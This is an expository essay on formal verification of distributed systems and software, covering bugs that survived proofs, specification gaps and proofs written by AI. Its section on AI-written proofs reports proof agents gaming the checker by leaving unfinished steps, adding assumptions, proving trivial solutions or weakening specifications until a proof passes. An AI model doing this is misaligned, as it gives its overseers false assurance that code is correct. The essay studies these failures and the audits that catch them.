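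P1 depends on time. Suppose a client relies on its lease for 10 seconds after requesting it, and other clients must wait until 12 seconds after the store granted it. If A checks its lease at 9.9 seconds and acts one second later, no other client can own the lock yet. But if A pauses for three seconds between the check and the action, B may already own the lock. No check inside the client can prevent this, because the pause can always come just after the check. The specification therefore requires the calling program to act within a fixed time of the check, called max_pause.

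P3 needs no clock because the store checks ownership as part of the write, so no pause can come between the check and the write. If A resumes an hour late, the store rejects its write. In the DynamoDB outage, a similar check of the plan's age during the write would have stopped the old plan.

However, a fenced write protects only data in the same store as the lock. An email or a command to a motor cannot depend on the store's counter, so for those the program has to rely on the lease and its timing. Clocks also help the system make progress, because if clients could take the lock from each other at any time, as in the minimal design above, every owner might lose it before writing.

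The client is written in Rust, and its central algorithm is separate from the code that communicates with the databases. Aeneas, a set of tools that translates Rust into Lean, makes it possible to prove properties of the algorithm's code itself. Brooker's proofs show, among other things, that this code never crashes with a Rust "panic" and that its timing logic is correct.

Properties that involve several clients and failures are hard to prove on the translated code, so Brooker also wrote a model of the protocol in Veil. With two clients, three steps and three writes, the model checker searched all 10,198,126 distinct states and found no violation. Inductive invariants extend P1 to systems of any size. He establishes P2 and P3 for the code with a refinement proof in Lean that connects the model to the translated Rust.

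If a mistake in the model kept a second client from ever acquiring the lock, a proof of mutual exclusion would succeed trivially. Brooker guards against this by adding the false claim that no second session ever acquires the lock and requiring the model checker to refute it. He also deliberately changes the proofs, the model and the simulation tests, and confirms that the checks then fail. The simulations inject faults and force 15 rare events to occur. The code that checks states in the Veil model also checks each simulated state.

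Each link rules out a different kind of error:

| Link | What it guarantees | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive invariant | The model is safe at any size | A fault that needs three clients escapes a search with two |
| Refinement proof | The core code does only what the model allows | The code reuses a fence number, while the model is still correct |
| Faithful translation from Rust to Lean | The proofs describe the real core code | The Lean version leaves out a mistake that is in the Rust |
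| Verified compiler | The machine code does only what the source allows | The compiler removes a necessary check |
| Accurate semantics for the databases | The store behaves as the proofs assume | The store checks the owner and writes in two separate steps, and a new owner takes over in between |

### What the lease client still takes on trust

The lease client has proofs for the invariant and the refinement, but its users must trust the other three links. For example, Aeneas could mistranslate the code. A project that converts TLA+ specifications into the verification language Verus has a similar gap. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that no proof shows that the converted specifications mean the same as the originals.

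The Rust compiler is not verified either. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a way to reduce the risk of relying on an unverified compiler. Lean now comes with a proof checker written and verified in Lean, and a Rust version proved equivalent to it, in the sense of refinement, using Aeneas. Running both on the same proof gives strong protection, because the Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to contain the same bug.

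The proof of P1 also relies on cvc5, an external solver. Veil can have Lean recheck a solver's proofs, which Pîrlea and colleagues say takes three to five times as long, and Brooker expects that further work could remove the need to trust cvc5. The code that communicates with the databases has simulation tests rather than a proof. The whole system also depends on the operating system. Brun, Achermann and colleagues note in *Beyond isolation* that verified operating systems exist, but that their specifications do not combine with those of applications into one proof for the whole stack.

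The specification itself is harder to check. Metadata's *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) argues that verification finds errors because people write the specification and the code separately, and the two disagree where somebody made a mistake. If an AI system derives the code from the specification, a mistake in the specification reappears in the code, and the proof still succeeds. A max_pause too short for real machines would be such a mistake in the lease client's specification. Brooker thinks this code probably has fewer bugs for its size than anything else he has written in 30 years, but he gives no record of failures in use to test that estimate against.

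## Bugs found in systems that had been proved correct

Brooker can only estimate how few bugs his lease client has. There is better evidence for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, because outsiders spent more than eight months looking for bugs in them. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read the code and specifications, listed the proofs' assumptions, and built tests that violated them. Their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and made system calls fail. The researchers also checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two, and for bugs known from unverified systems.

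They found 16 bugs. None was in the distributed protocols, although they had searched for protocol bugs specifically.

### The trusted computing base

A proof about a system holds of the running system only if everything in its trusted computing base is correct. This includes the specification, the tools that check and compile the code, and the libraries, operating system and hardware underneath. It also includes the *shim layer*, a small amount of unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. The 16 bugs were in these places:

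| System | Shim layer | Verification tools | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The interfaces between the proved code and everything else typically total a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. But Fonseca and colleagues deliberately excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so their study does not show that those parts are sound.

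### A packet that arrived twice

Chapar's proof guarantees causal consistency, so nobody should see a reply without the request it answers. In one test, client A writes "NA" under the name *key* and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under the name *key-effect*. The network then delivers a second copy of A's first write to the server that client C uses:

| Message reaching C's server | *key* | *key-effect* |
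|---|---|---|
| A's first write | NA | (empty) |
| A's second write | Request | (empty) |
| B's write | Request | Reply |
| Second copy of A's first write | NA | Reply |

Client C now sees the reply but not the request it answers. Before applying an update, the server checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. This check stops updates that arrive too early, but an old update always passes it.

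Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the real servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat and reorder packets. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds whenever the network has the properties stated in their semantics. They are right about the theorem, but a client can still get the wrong answer when the real network lacks those properties. The assumption was also avoidable, because Verdi has a proved component that discards repeated messages, and IronFleet's network model includes duplicates.

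Hardware can also break an assumption. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, describe a 2012 proof that the seL4 kernel stops separated programs from passing information to each other through stored data. The researchers warned that the proof might miss processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such state on the type of processor they had modelled. The hardware model omitted it because the kernel did not use it. The kernel also failed to clear it when switching programs, so one program could use it to signal to another.

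### Unproved code, and a crash in proved code

Five of the 11 shim-layer bugs involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved resource limits. Nine of them could make servers crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to keep a service available.

Verdi's server, for example, used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them inside the data. A client could put a line break and a second command into the name of a record, and the server would run both commands. It would then send two answers where the client expected one, so later requests would get the answers to earlier ones.

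Another bug lost data. After every 1,000 events, the server saved a snapshot of its state, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. If it crashed in between, both were gone. Raft's guarantees depend on servers keeping the data they have stored, so no proof about the protocol could prevent this loss.

One crash came from code that Rocq had generated from a proved function. When a server that had been offline requested the entries it had missed, the function built the list by calling itself once per entry. With more than 500,000 entries, the function ran out of stack memory and the leader crashed. The recovering server could then crash each new leader in turn. Verdi's proof covers the list the function returns, but not the memory needed to build it.

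IronFleet had no shim-layer bugs and the fewest unproved components. For example, its developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, while Verdi had two bugs involving oversized messages. This suggests that extending proofs to more of the system removes such bugs, at least where the limits can be stated precisely.

### Specifications that allow too much

IronFleet's replicated server recognises repeated requests and carries out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A client that resent "add one" after a lost reply could then raise a counter by two. The developers confirmed that the specification did not require requests to run exactly once, but they did not consider this a bug, because they already knew about it, did not understand the guarantee to cover it, and said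 the application could filter out duplicates itself. The disagreement is itself a problem, because a programmer who uses the library could easily assume that each request runs exactly once.

Chapar's specification bug was in a sample client that reads a post and then the photo it refers to. The client should have checked that the photo was there, but it checked a second time that the post was there, so the check would have passed on any store.

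Errors like these are hard to notice because the program still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly disables pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If a damaged program still passes, the specification may be too weak. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement. Brooker's deliberate changes to his lease client apply the same idea.

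The three remaining bugs were in IronFleet's tools, in the code around the verifier's core. The package included a prover with incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed. The build program stopped reading the output at a message that reported no errors, before the line about the crash, so it accepted every program, including one that asserted "false". Separately, interrupting the verifier made it report success.

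The researchers turned their tests into a toolkit called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It runs the shim layer without the proved code, simulates network and disk faults, and gives the verifier programs it should reject. It misses the stack overflow, the sample client's useless check and the interrupted verifier.

### Bugs in systems without proofs

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 confirmed bugs that were not minor, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Another 230 were in storage on a single machine, and 160 were in management tools.

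The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were mostly large products with many users and the proved ones were research prototypes. The count of zero protocol bugs in the proved systems also needs caution, because those systems lacked some features. Another 32 of the 555 bugs involved adding or removing servers, which Verdi's version of Raft does not support, and none of the three proved systems ran several threads on one server. Still, eight months of expert searching is a demanding test, and it found no protocol bugs because a mistake in proved code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

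In the same data, only about 2% of the reported bugs were protocol bugs. These may well have been among the worst, but a team that proved its protocol correct and changed nothing else would still have had most of its bug reports.

### Raft written by hand

Most companies that use Raft run code that programmers wrote from its published description. Lim, Primi and Padhye (2026) of Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, ran several of these programs in a simulated network with delays and broken connections. A client sent random commands to three servers. Each server combined the commands into a single running value, so servers that applied different commands ended up with different values. They found bugs in every implementation they tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

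The most serious bug in HashiCorp Raft is a race inside one server. Raft divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each. Suppose that server B has won term 6, while server A, after receiving a late vote, is still acting as the leader of term 5:

1. A client sends command X to A, which starts to prepare a log entry for it.
2. A heartbeat from B arrives at A. A separate thread handles it and changes A's current term to 6.
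3. A's main thread labels X with term 6 and sends it to the other servers.
4. B puts a different command, Y, at the same position in the log, also with term 6.

Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, so the servers do not notice the conflict and their copies diverge. As in the DynamoDB outage, something changed between a check and the action that depended on it. Raft's design assumes that each server handles one message at a time, but HashiCorp's programmers made an exception for heartbeats, presumably to avoid unnecessary elections.

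Two other bugs could leave a server or the whole cluster stuck. They were in features that Raft's TLA+ specification omits: handing leadership to a chosen server, and sending a snapshot to a server that has fallen far behind.

Lim and colleagues conclude that even with machine-checked verification "you're verifying the model and not the implementation itself". That is true of the programs they tested, none of which had a proof of its own code, but not of Verdi or IronFleet, whose proofs cover executable code. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it published its test program and its report on HashiCorp Raft, so others can check them. The findings are best read as a measure of how often a correct design is implemented incorrectly when no proof connects the design to the code.

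### A dispute about cryptographic libraries

The newest evidence comes from proved code in wide use. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits such code. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code, and four were errors in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a 32-bit message counter return to zero, so the library reused a number that must be unique for each message. That takes about 4.3 billion messages, but the consequences for secrecy are severe.

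Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to the first findings in February. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components have stayed free of them. His example is HACL\*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, which consists of 135,000 lines generated from proved code and 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. Over nine years, the bugs users found were most often in the connecting code, and the developers twice found errors in the specifications. According to Bhargavan, nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

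Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) responded by reporting three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs. One concerns ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard designed to resist quantum computers. Part of ML-KEM expands a *d*-bit number *x* by calculating 3329 × *x* / 2^*d* and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor, 2^(*d*−1), before dividing. The specification always added 1664, the right number for a different function that divides by 3329. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

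The Rust code that people run was correct, so trying to prove that it met this specification should have failed and exposed the specification's error. But the build settings made the proof tool accept that module without checking it, while the project's status page listed it as verified. According to Bhargavan's post, every change must pass verification again before the developers accept it. But Symbolic Software found that the default settings skipped several modules and that no automated run checked the slow ones.

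By Kobeissi's own classification, none of the 13 is a fault in running code that a completed proof covered, which supports Bhargavan's claim about the method. The evidence gives much less support to the way the project described its coverage, because a user who read "verified" on the status page had no way to know that nobody had run the proof. Kobeissi finds the same types of gap in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ in how well they document their scope and run their proofs automatically.

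Cryspen has accepted at least some of the findings. Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems in its February security advisory. Symbolic Software (2026) notes that the company also fixed two places where the running code departed from the digital signature standard.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A system can meet its specification and still fail its users. *Correct and Computable Specifications in Lean* (Sorensen, 2026) lists smart contracts (programs that manage money on a blockchain) that lost millions while running as written. In 2022, an attacker briefly borrowed enough voting power to control the Beanstalk project and took about $77 million. A proof that the contract's code followed its voting rules would not have prevented this, because the rules allowed it.

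In distributed systems, the main example is metastable failures, which outlast whatever triggered them. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple one. In each time step, a server can answer 35 requests and clients send 30 new ones. A client that has no answer resends its request every four steps.

As long as fewer than 140 requests are waiting, each is answered within four steps, and the server's spare capacity of five requests per step clears the queue. If a surge leaves 175 requests waiting, a new request takes about five steps, and its client sends a second copy before the answer arrives. Once this happens to every request, the server receives 60 per step but can answer only 35, so the queue grows by 25 per step even though the surge is over. When the wait passes eight steps, every request arrives three times.

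The service in this example becomes useless even though it satisfies both the safety property "every answer is correct" and the liveness property "every request eventually gets an answer". The liveness property holds because a server that takes requests in order will eventually reach each one. The liveness theorem for IronFleet's replicated server assumes that clients keep repeating their requests, which sustains the overload here.

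Each part is also reasonable on its own. Retrying protects clients from lost messages, and the server answers whatever it receives. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable fault as a cycle in which each component's attempt to stabilise itself destabilises another, so checking the components separately cannot reveal it. In this example, the server can break the cycle by keeping new requests in a separate queue and serving them first, because there are only 30 per step and it can always handle that many.

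*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. Since then, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) has combined queueing theory, simulation and emulation to predict when a service is vulnerable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues go further. After an incident at a large gaming platform, they proved that a redesigned cluster manager recovers from every shock that a stated adversary can cause. Proof can cover metastable failures only if somebody states recovery as a requirement and models load and scheduling realistically, and even then a surge outside the model remains possible.

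The cost of omitting such requirements can be higher than that of the original bug. In the October 2025 outage, Amazon's virtual servers had problems for about 12 hours after DynamoDB itself had recovered, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

### Did proof move the bugs or remove them?

Proof mostly left the bugs at the edges of these systems where they were, rather than moving them there. Unverified systems have such bugs too: the 555 reports include 17 in communication, 8 in recovery and 21 in logging and snapshots. There are exceptions, because developers sometimes change a system to make a proof possible. Murray and van Oorschot mention that a scheduler added to seL4 for a proof about stored data might have allowed programs to signal through timing instead.

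The other reading, that proof removed the hardest bugs, has stronger support. Verdi's developers had proved that all servers apply the same commands in the same order, which is the property that failed in Antithesis's tests. Fonseca and colleagues could not find a protocol bug that broke this property in Verdi. The bugs that remained were also easier to find. PK caught most of them with fairly simple tests, whereas the race in HashiCorp Raft had survived years of use in production.

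Bugs that are easy to find can still do great harm. Verdi's snapshot bug destroyed data as thoroughly as a protocol bug could have. Proof makes a system more reliable only if its developers also test the unproved parts. They may test less when a system is called "verified", but none of these studies measures whether they do.

To compare verified and ordinary systems more directly, researchers could repair the known shim-layer bugs in Verdi, remove the features Verdi lacks from an ordinary Raft program, and run Antithesis's test on both for the same length of time. If only the ordinary program's replicas diverged, that would be much better evidence that proof improves reliability than a comparison between a research prototype and a large commercial product.

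## Proofs written by AI, and how far the proof checker can be trusted

Most software has never been proved correct, mainly because proofs have taken so much work to write. In 2026, AI systems began to write proofs in hours that would have taken experts months. Hardly anyone will read these proofs, so their value depends on the program that checks them and on the statement they prove.

### The cost of a proof

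Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, or one person-year for about every 435 lines of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

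Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change the economics of verification. A model that makes up nonsense while writing a proof does no harm, because the checker rejects the attempt and the agent tries again. He also thought AI-written code made proofs more necessary, since he would rather see such code proved correct than reviewed by people. Brooker's lease client fits this prediction, taking three hours of his time and a day of a coding agent's, but it is a small program. It was less clear whether agents could verify a whole distributed store.

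### Developing the code and the proof together

Coding agents tend to write a program first and verify it afterwards, so they find out only at the end if the design is wrong or hard to reason about. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), agents write the code and its proof together in small steps, and Rocq checks each step.

Their introductory example is a counter with a starting state, an operation "inc" that adds one, and an operation "read". The specification has two requirements:

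- read(start) = 0
- read(inc(*s*)) = read(*s*) + 1, for every state *s*

The agent can choose how to store the count. Suppose it uses a list whose length is the count. It can define "read" as the length of the list and prove the first requirement, since an empty list has length 0. It leaves "inc" and the second requirement as marked gaps, and Rocq checks everything around them. The agent then defines "inc" as adding one item to the list and proves the second requirement.

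When Rocq rejects a step, the agent repairs it or goes back to an earlier version. Rocq can also accept an unfinished file whose proof will later fail, because a gap can stand in for a false claim. A design can therefore look sound for hours before the agent finds that it cannot fill the last gap. Another agent then suggests intermediate results to prove, or reads the log of failed attempts and starts again with a new design.

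For Chapar's specification of causal consistency, the first design kept everything a server stored in one large object. Each part of the proof had to deal with all keys and messages at once, and the work stalled. The new design gave each key its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per key. It took 10 hours and cost $148, whereas Chapar's developers had reported 9 to 12 months of expert effort. Agarwal and colleagues call this about 200 times faster, which matches the 12-month figure at 160 working hours a month.

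They tried the method three times on each of seven specifications for key-value stores, and gave the coding agents Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) the same prompt and budget:

| Guarantee | Codex | Claude Code | New method | Time and cost of new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients see their own writes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2 hours, $52 |
| Each client's writes take effect in order | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3 hours, $58 |
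| Both of the above | 0/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 5 hours, $93 |
| Clients never go back to older data | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 7 hours, $102 |
| Causal consistency, for chosen topics only | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 10 hours, $136 |
| Causal consistency, Chapar's version | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 10 hours, $148 |
| Causal consistency, new version | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 11 hours, $155 |

Each coding agent succeeded in most runs on only two of the seven specifications. Chapar's published proof may have been in the model's training data, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because Codex ran on the same model as the new method and failed, and the other six specifications were new. Both coding agents now use much stronger models, so the table is better evidence that the method works than that coding agents cannot do the task.

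Experiments that removed parts of the system support the same conclusion. When the agents had to settle on a complete program before starting the proof, they still succeeded in most runs only on the easiest specification. When Rocq returned only "accepted" or "rejected", and not what remained to be proved, they succeeded on no specification more than once in three runs.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested programs written without any proof. For four of the guarantees, Codex wrote 100 programs and the researchers checked the best one. One of the four chosen programs was correct when the prompt included the formal specification, and none was when it included a plain English description instead. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a precise specification doesn't help a program's author much, whether human or machine, unless something checks the program against it.

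The proved programs also had up to three times the throughput of one of Chapar's hand-written programs. The hand-written programs stored data in structures that kept growing as clients wrote, and many reads had to work through a long chain of old writes. The new ones used compact tables or balanced trees.

On existing benchmarks the method also beat the best published results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved | Best earlier result |
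|---|---|---|---|
| VerKer | Proofs about Linux kernel code | 39 of 60 | 18 |
| VeriSoftBench | Proofs from 23 verification projects | 432 of 500 | 205 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Proofs from eight Rust projects | 838 of 849 | 797 |
| VERINA | Small programs with proofs, in Lean | 176 of 189 | 38 |
| AlgoVeri | Algorithms with proofs | 65 of 77 | 31 |

Some of these gains probably come from newer models. Compared with Codex on the same prompt and model, the system showed an improvement of 10% on one benchmark, 20% on another and 51% on a third. It also rebuilt and proved all 15 files of IronFleet's lock service in Dafny from the original specification.

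The low price does not include the six new specifications, which took an expert a few days to write. These specifications do not cover adding and removing servers or recovering from faults. Users must also trust the conversion from Rocq to OCaml, the OCaml compiler and the shim layer, none of which the proofs cover. Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in Verdi and Chapar in the shim layer, so cheaper proofs of the same kind would not have caught them.

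### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers far more code, with a much simpler specification. Anthropic and Theorem, a software-verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test contains a ready-made specification because whoever wrote it had already decided what must never happen.

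EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

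The Russian news site OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs were in released code that many programs use, so they are better evidence of practical benefit than a flaw in an unbuilt design. It is harder to know how much the proofs contributed, since Anthropic itself observes that AI now finds bugs easily. A fair comparison would give Claude the same time to look for bugs without proving anything.

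The guarantee for the 123 verified libraries has limits. Claude could not prove some of the targets. Others needed code changes first, so their proofs apply only to the changed versions. A library proven never to crash can also still return wrong answers.

None of the no-crash proofs covered concurrency. They model each program as a single thread, so nothing else can change a value between a check and the action that depends on it. Such a proof could hold for Firefox's JavaScript engine without ruling out the race condition on its count of code blocks. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads parts of its code when it runs.

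AI-written formal models have exposed concurrency bugs elsewhere. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, welcome the result but point out that finding bugs this way does not show that the code is now correct.

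### When the checker itself is wrong

All these results depend on the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because the checker is a small program that is itself verified. Lean's official kernel, written in C++, had not been verified. Lean's developers published two accounts of kernel faults in August 2026, and in October de Moura wrote that AI agents were very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including in its kernel.

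The serious kind is a soundness fault, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. A single one makes every result doubtful. If a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, for example, adding 11 to both sides gives 11 = 12. A program that loses an update and records 11 can then be proved to meet a specification that requires 12. Any other false claim can be proved in a similar way.

A person who writes down an argument they believe is unlikely to hit such a fault by accident, but an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof has many more chances to hit one, and it may settle for anything that passes.

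Lean's developers responded by making it easy to check a proof more than once. A new command exports a proof and rechecks it with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel, inside a sandbox that protects the rest of the computer. The strictest setting also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops when its memory becomes corrupted. The ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer without warning.

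One of the four, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean project. The consistency proof builds on work by Mario Carneiro that interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Roughly, each statement becomes a set, which is empty if the statement is false, and a proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. Everything that con-leche accepts fits this interpretation, so it cannot accept a proof of 0 = 1, which would have to be a member of the empty set.

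The argument assumes that the set theory is consistent, an assumption few mathematicians would worry about. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system able to express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

A more practical weakness is that the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, and faults in that kernel were one reason for wanting a verified one. If the official kernel wrongly accepted a step, con-leche could have a fault too. The same fault is unlikely to let through both this proof and a later invalid one, and rechecking the consistency proof with an independently written kernel would reduce the risk further. The proof also doesn't cover Lean's compiler, so the project added the Rust version.

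Proof size and language limit where people can use these extra checks. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library, which has 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But one recent proof project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale that far. The 180 million lines about open-source libraries are in Rocq, so Lean's new kernels cannot check them.

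### What "checked in Lean" means

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard offers tests for such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, some with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Buzzard first asks whether the statement in Lean matches the statement in the paper. His example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for whole numbers *n* ≥ 3 the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The Lean version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it in a sound system.

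For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code proves a different result and does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

Long definitions make the comparison harder. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the result. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The specifications and processor definitions behind the proofs about Signal pose the same problem.

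He next asks whether the code compiles, which can be surprisingly hard to find out. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to make any claim about the work until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

A proof that compiles can still have gaps, because Rocq and Lean both let authors mark a step as unfinished or add an assumption. Both can also list every assumption a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for such gaps without going through the proof.

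AI agents often leave such gaps. Agarwal and colleagues end each run with a script that checks for unfinished steps, added assumptions and trivial solutions. With the script, 20 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof. Without it, only 7 of 21 did, while nine left gaps or assumptions and five proved something trivial. These misleading results didn't require a fault in Rocq's kernel, so for everyday use this kind of audit probably matters more than a second kernel.

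### A correct proof of a weak specification

One of the trivial solutions was a useless key-value store whose check rejected every incoming write. The causal consistency theorem held for it because a store that never accepts a write can never show a reply before the message it answers.

A weak specification can look much more convincing than that. The blog kirancodes.me discusses a compression library written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems says that for any data under one gigabyte,

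decompress(compress(data)) = data.

The theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original would hold even if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, and every kernel would accept the one-line proof. Such a library would not make files smaller or open files that anyone else had compressed. The theorem also doesn't cover what "decompress" does with a damaged or malicious file, because it applies only to the output of "compress".

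A second requirement, that the output follow the standard zlib format, rules out the program that does nothing. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for that format. But the format allows data to be stored uncompressed, so a program that wraps its input in the right headers would meet both requirements. A third requirement, on output size, is needed to rule this out, and it must be worded carefully because no method can shrink every file.

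People wrote faulty specifications before AI. IronFleet's, for example, allowed a server to carry out a request twice. AI makes it more likely that a specification that requires too little will go unnoticed. When a specification requires too much, the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason, but when it requires too little, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. An agent that may change the specification until a proof succeeds will therefore tend to end up with a weak one.

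For this reason Agarwal and colleagues forbid their agents to change the specification. In DeepMind's work on Signal, as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it, one agent writes specifications under human guidance, and separate agents must prove the approved version. These rules stop an agent from weakening a specification, but they don't help if it was too weak from the start.

Buzzard remarks that the best evidence that the 5,600 lines of definitions about finite groups are correct is that the theorem could be proved from them. This is reasonable for that theorem, because many mistakes in the definitions would make it false. A successful proof is weaker evidence for software definitions, because leaving out a requirement usually makes the proof easier.

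Specifications therefore need their own tests. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal definition of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard Python interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. A mistake in the formal definition would have shown up as a disagreement, even if the proof was correct.

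This kind of test needs an existing program whose behaviour people accept as right, and a new protocol usually has none. Agarwal and colleagues suggest an agent that uses ordinary language to question the people who want the system until the ambiguities are gone, but they have not built one.

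## Software that moves machines: proofs that include physics

To prove that a self-driving car will stop in time, engineers have to describe its brakes and the road mathematically, as well as its program. The description of the brakes and road comes from physics and measurement, and a proof checker will not detect errors in it.

A car's software makes decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously. A model that combines both is a *hybrid system*. Timed automata are a simple kind, whose only continuous quantities are clocks. In a general hybrid system, a quantity such as speed or temperature can follow its own differential equation, which gives its rate of change.

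### A car as a program

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes *differential dynamic logic*, or dL, in which people can state and prove properties of hybrid systems. It includes a small programming language that treats differential equations as statements. Suppose a car drives straight towards an obstacle at distance *d* with speed *v*. At least once every ε seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at *A* and braking at *b*:

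( (?C; a := A ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )\*

- "?C" tests the condition *C* and discards the run if *C* is false.
- "∪" means that the program may do either of two things. Here it may accelerate if *C* holds, and it may always brake.
- The braces contain the motion. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and the speed changes at rate *a*. The part after "&" keeps the car from rolling backwards and returns control to the software after at most ε seconds.
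- The star repeats everything any number of times.

The program does not specify which choice the controller makes when both are possible. A proof about the program therefore covers every controller that follows the rules, whether cautious or aggressive.

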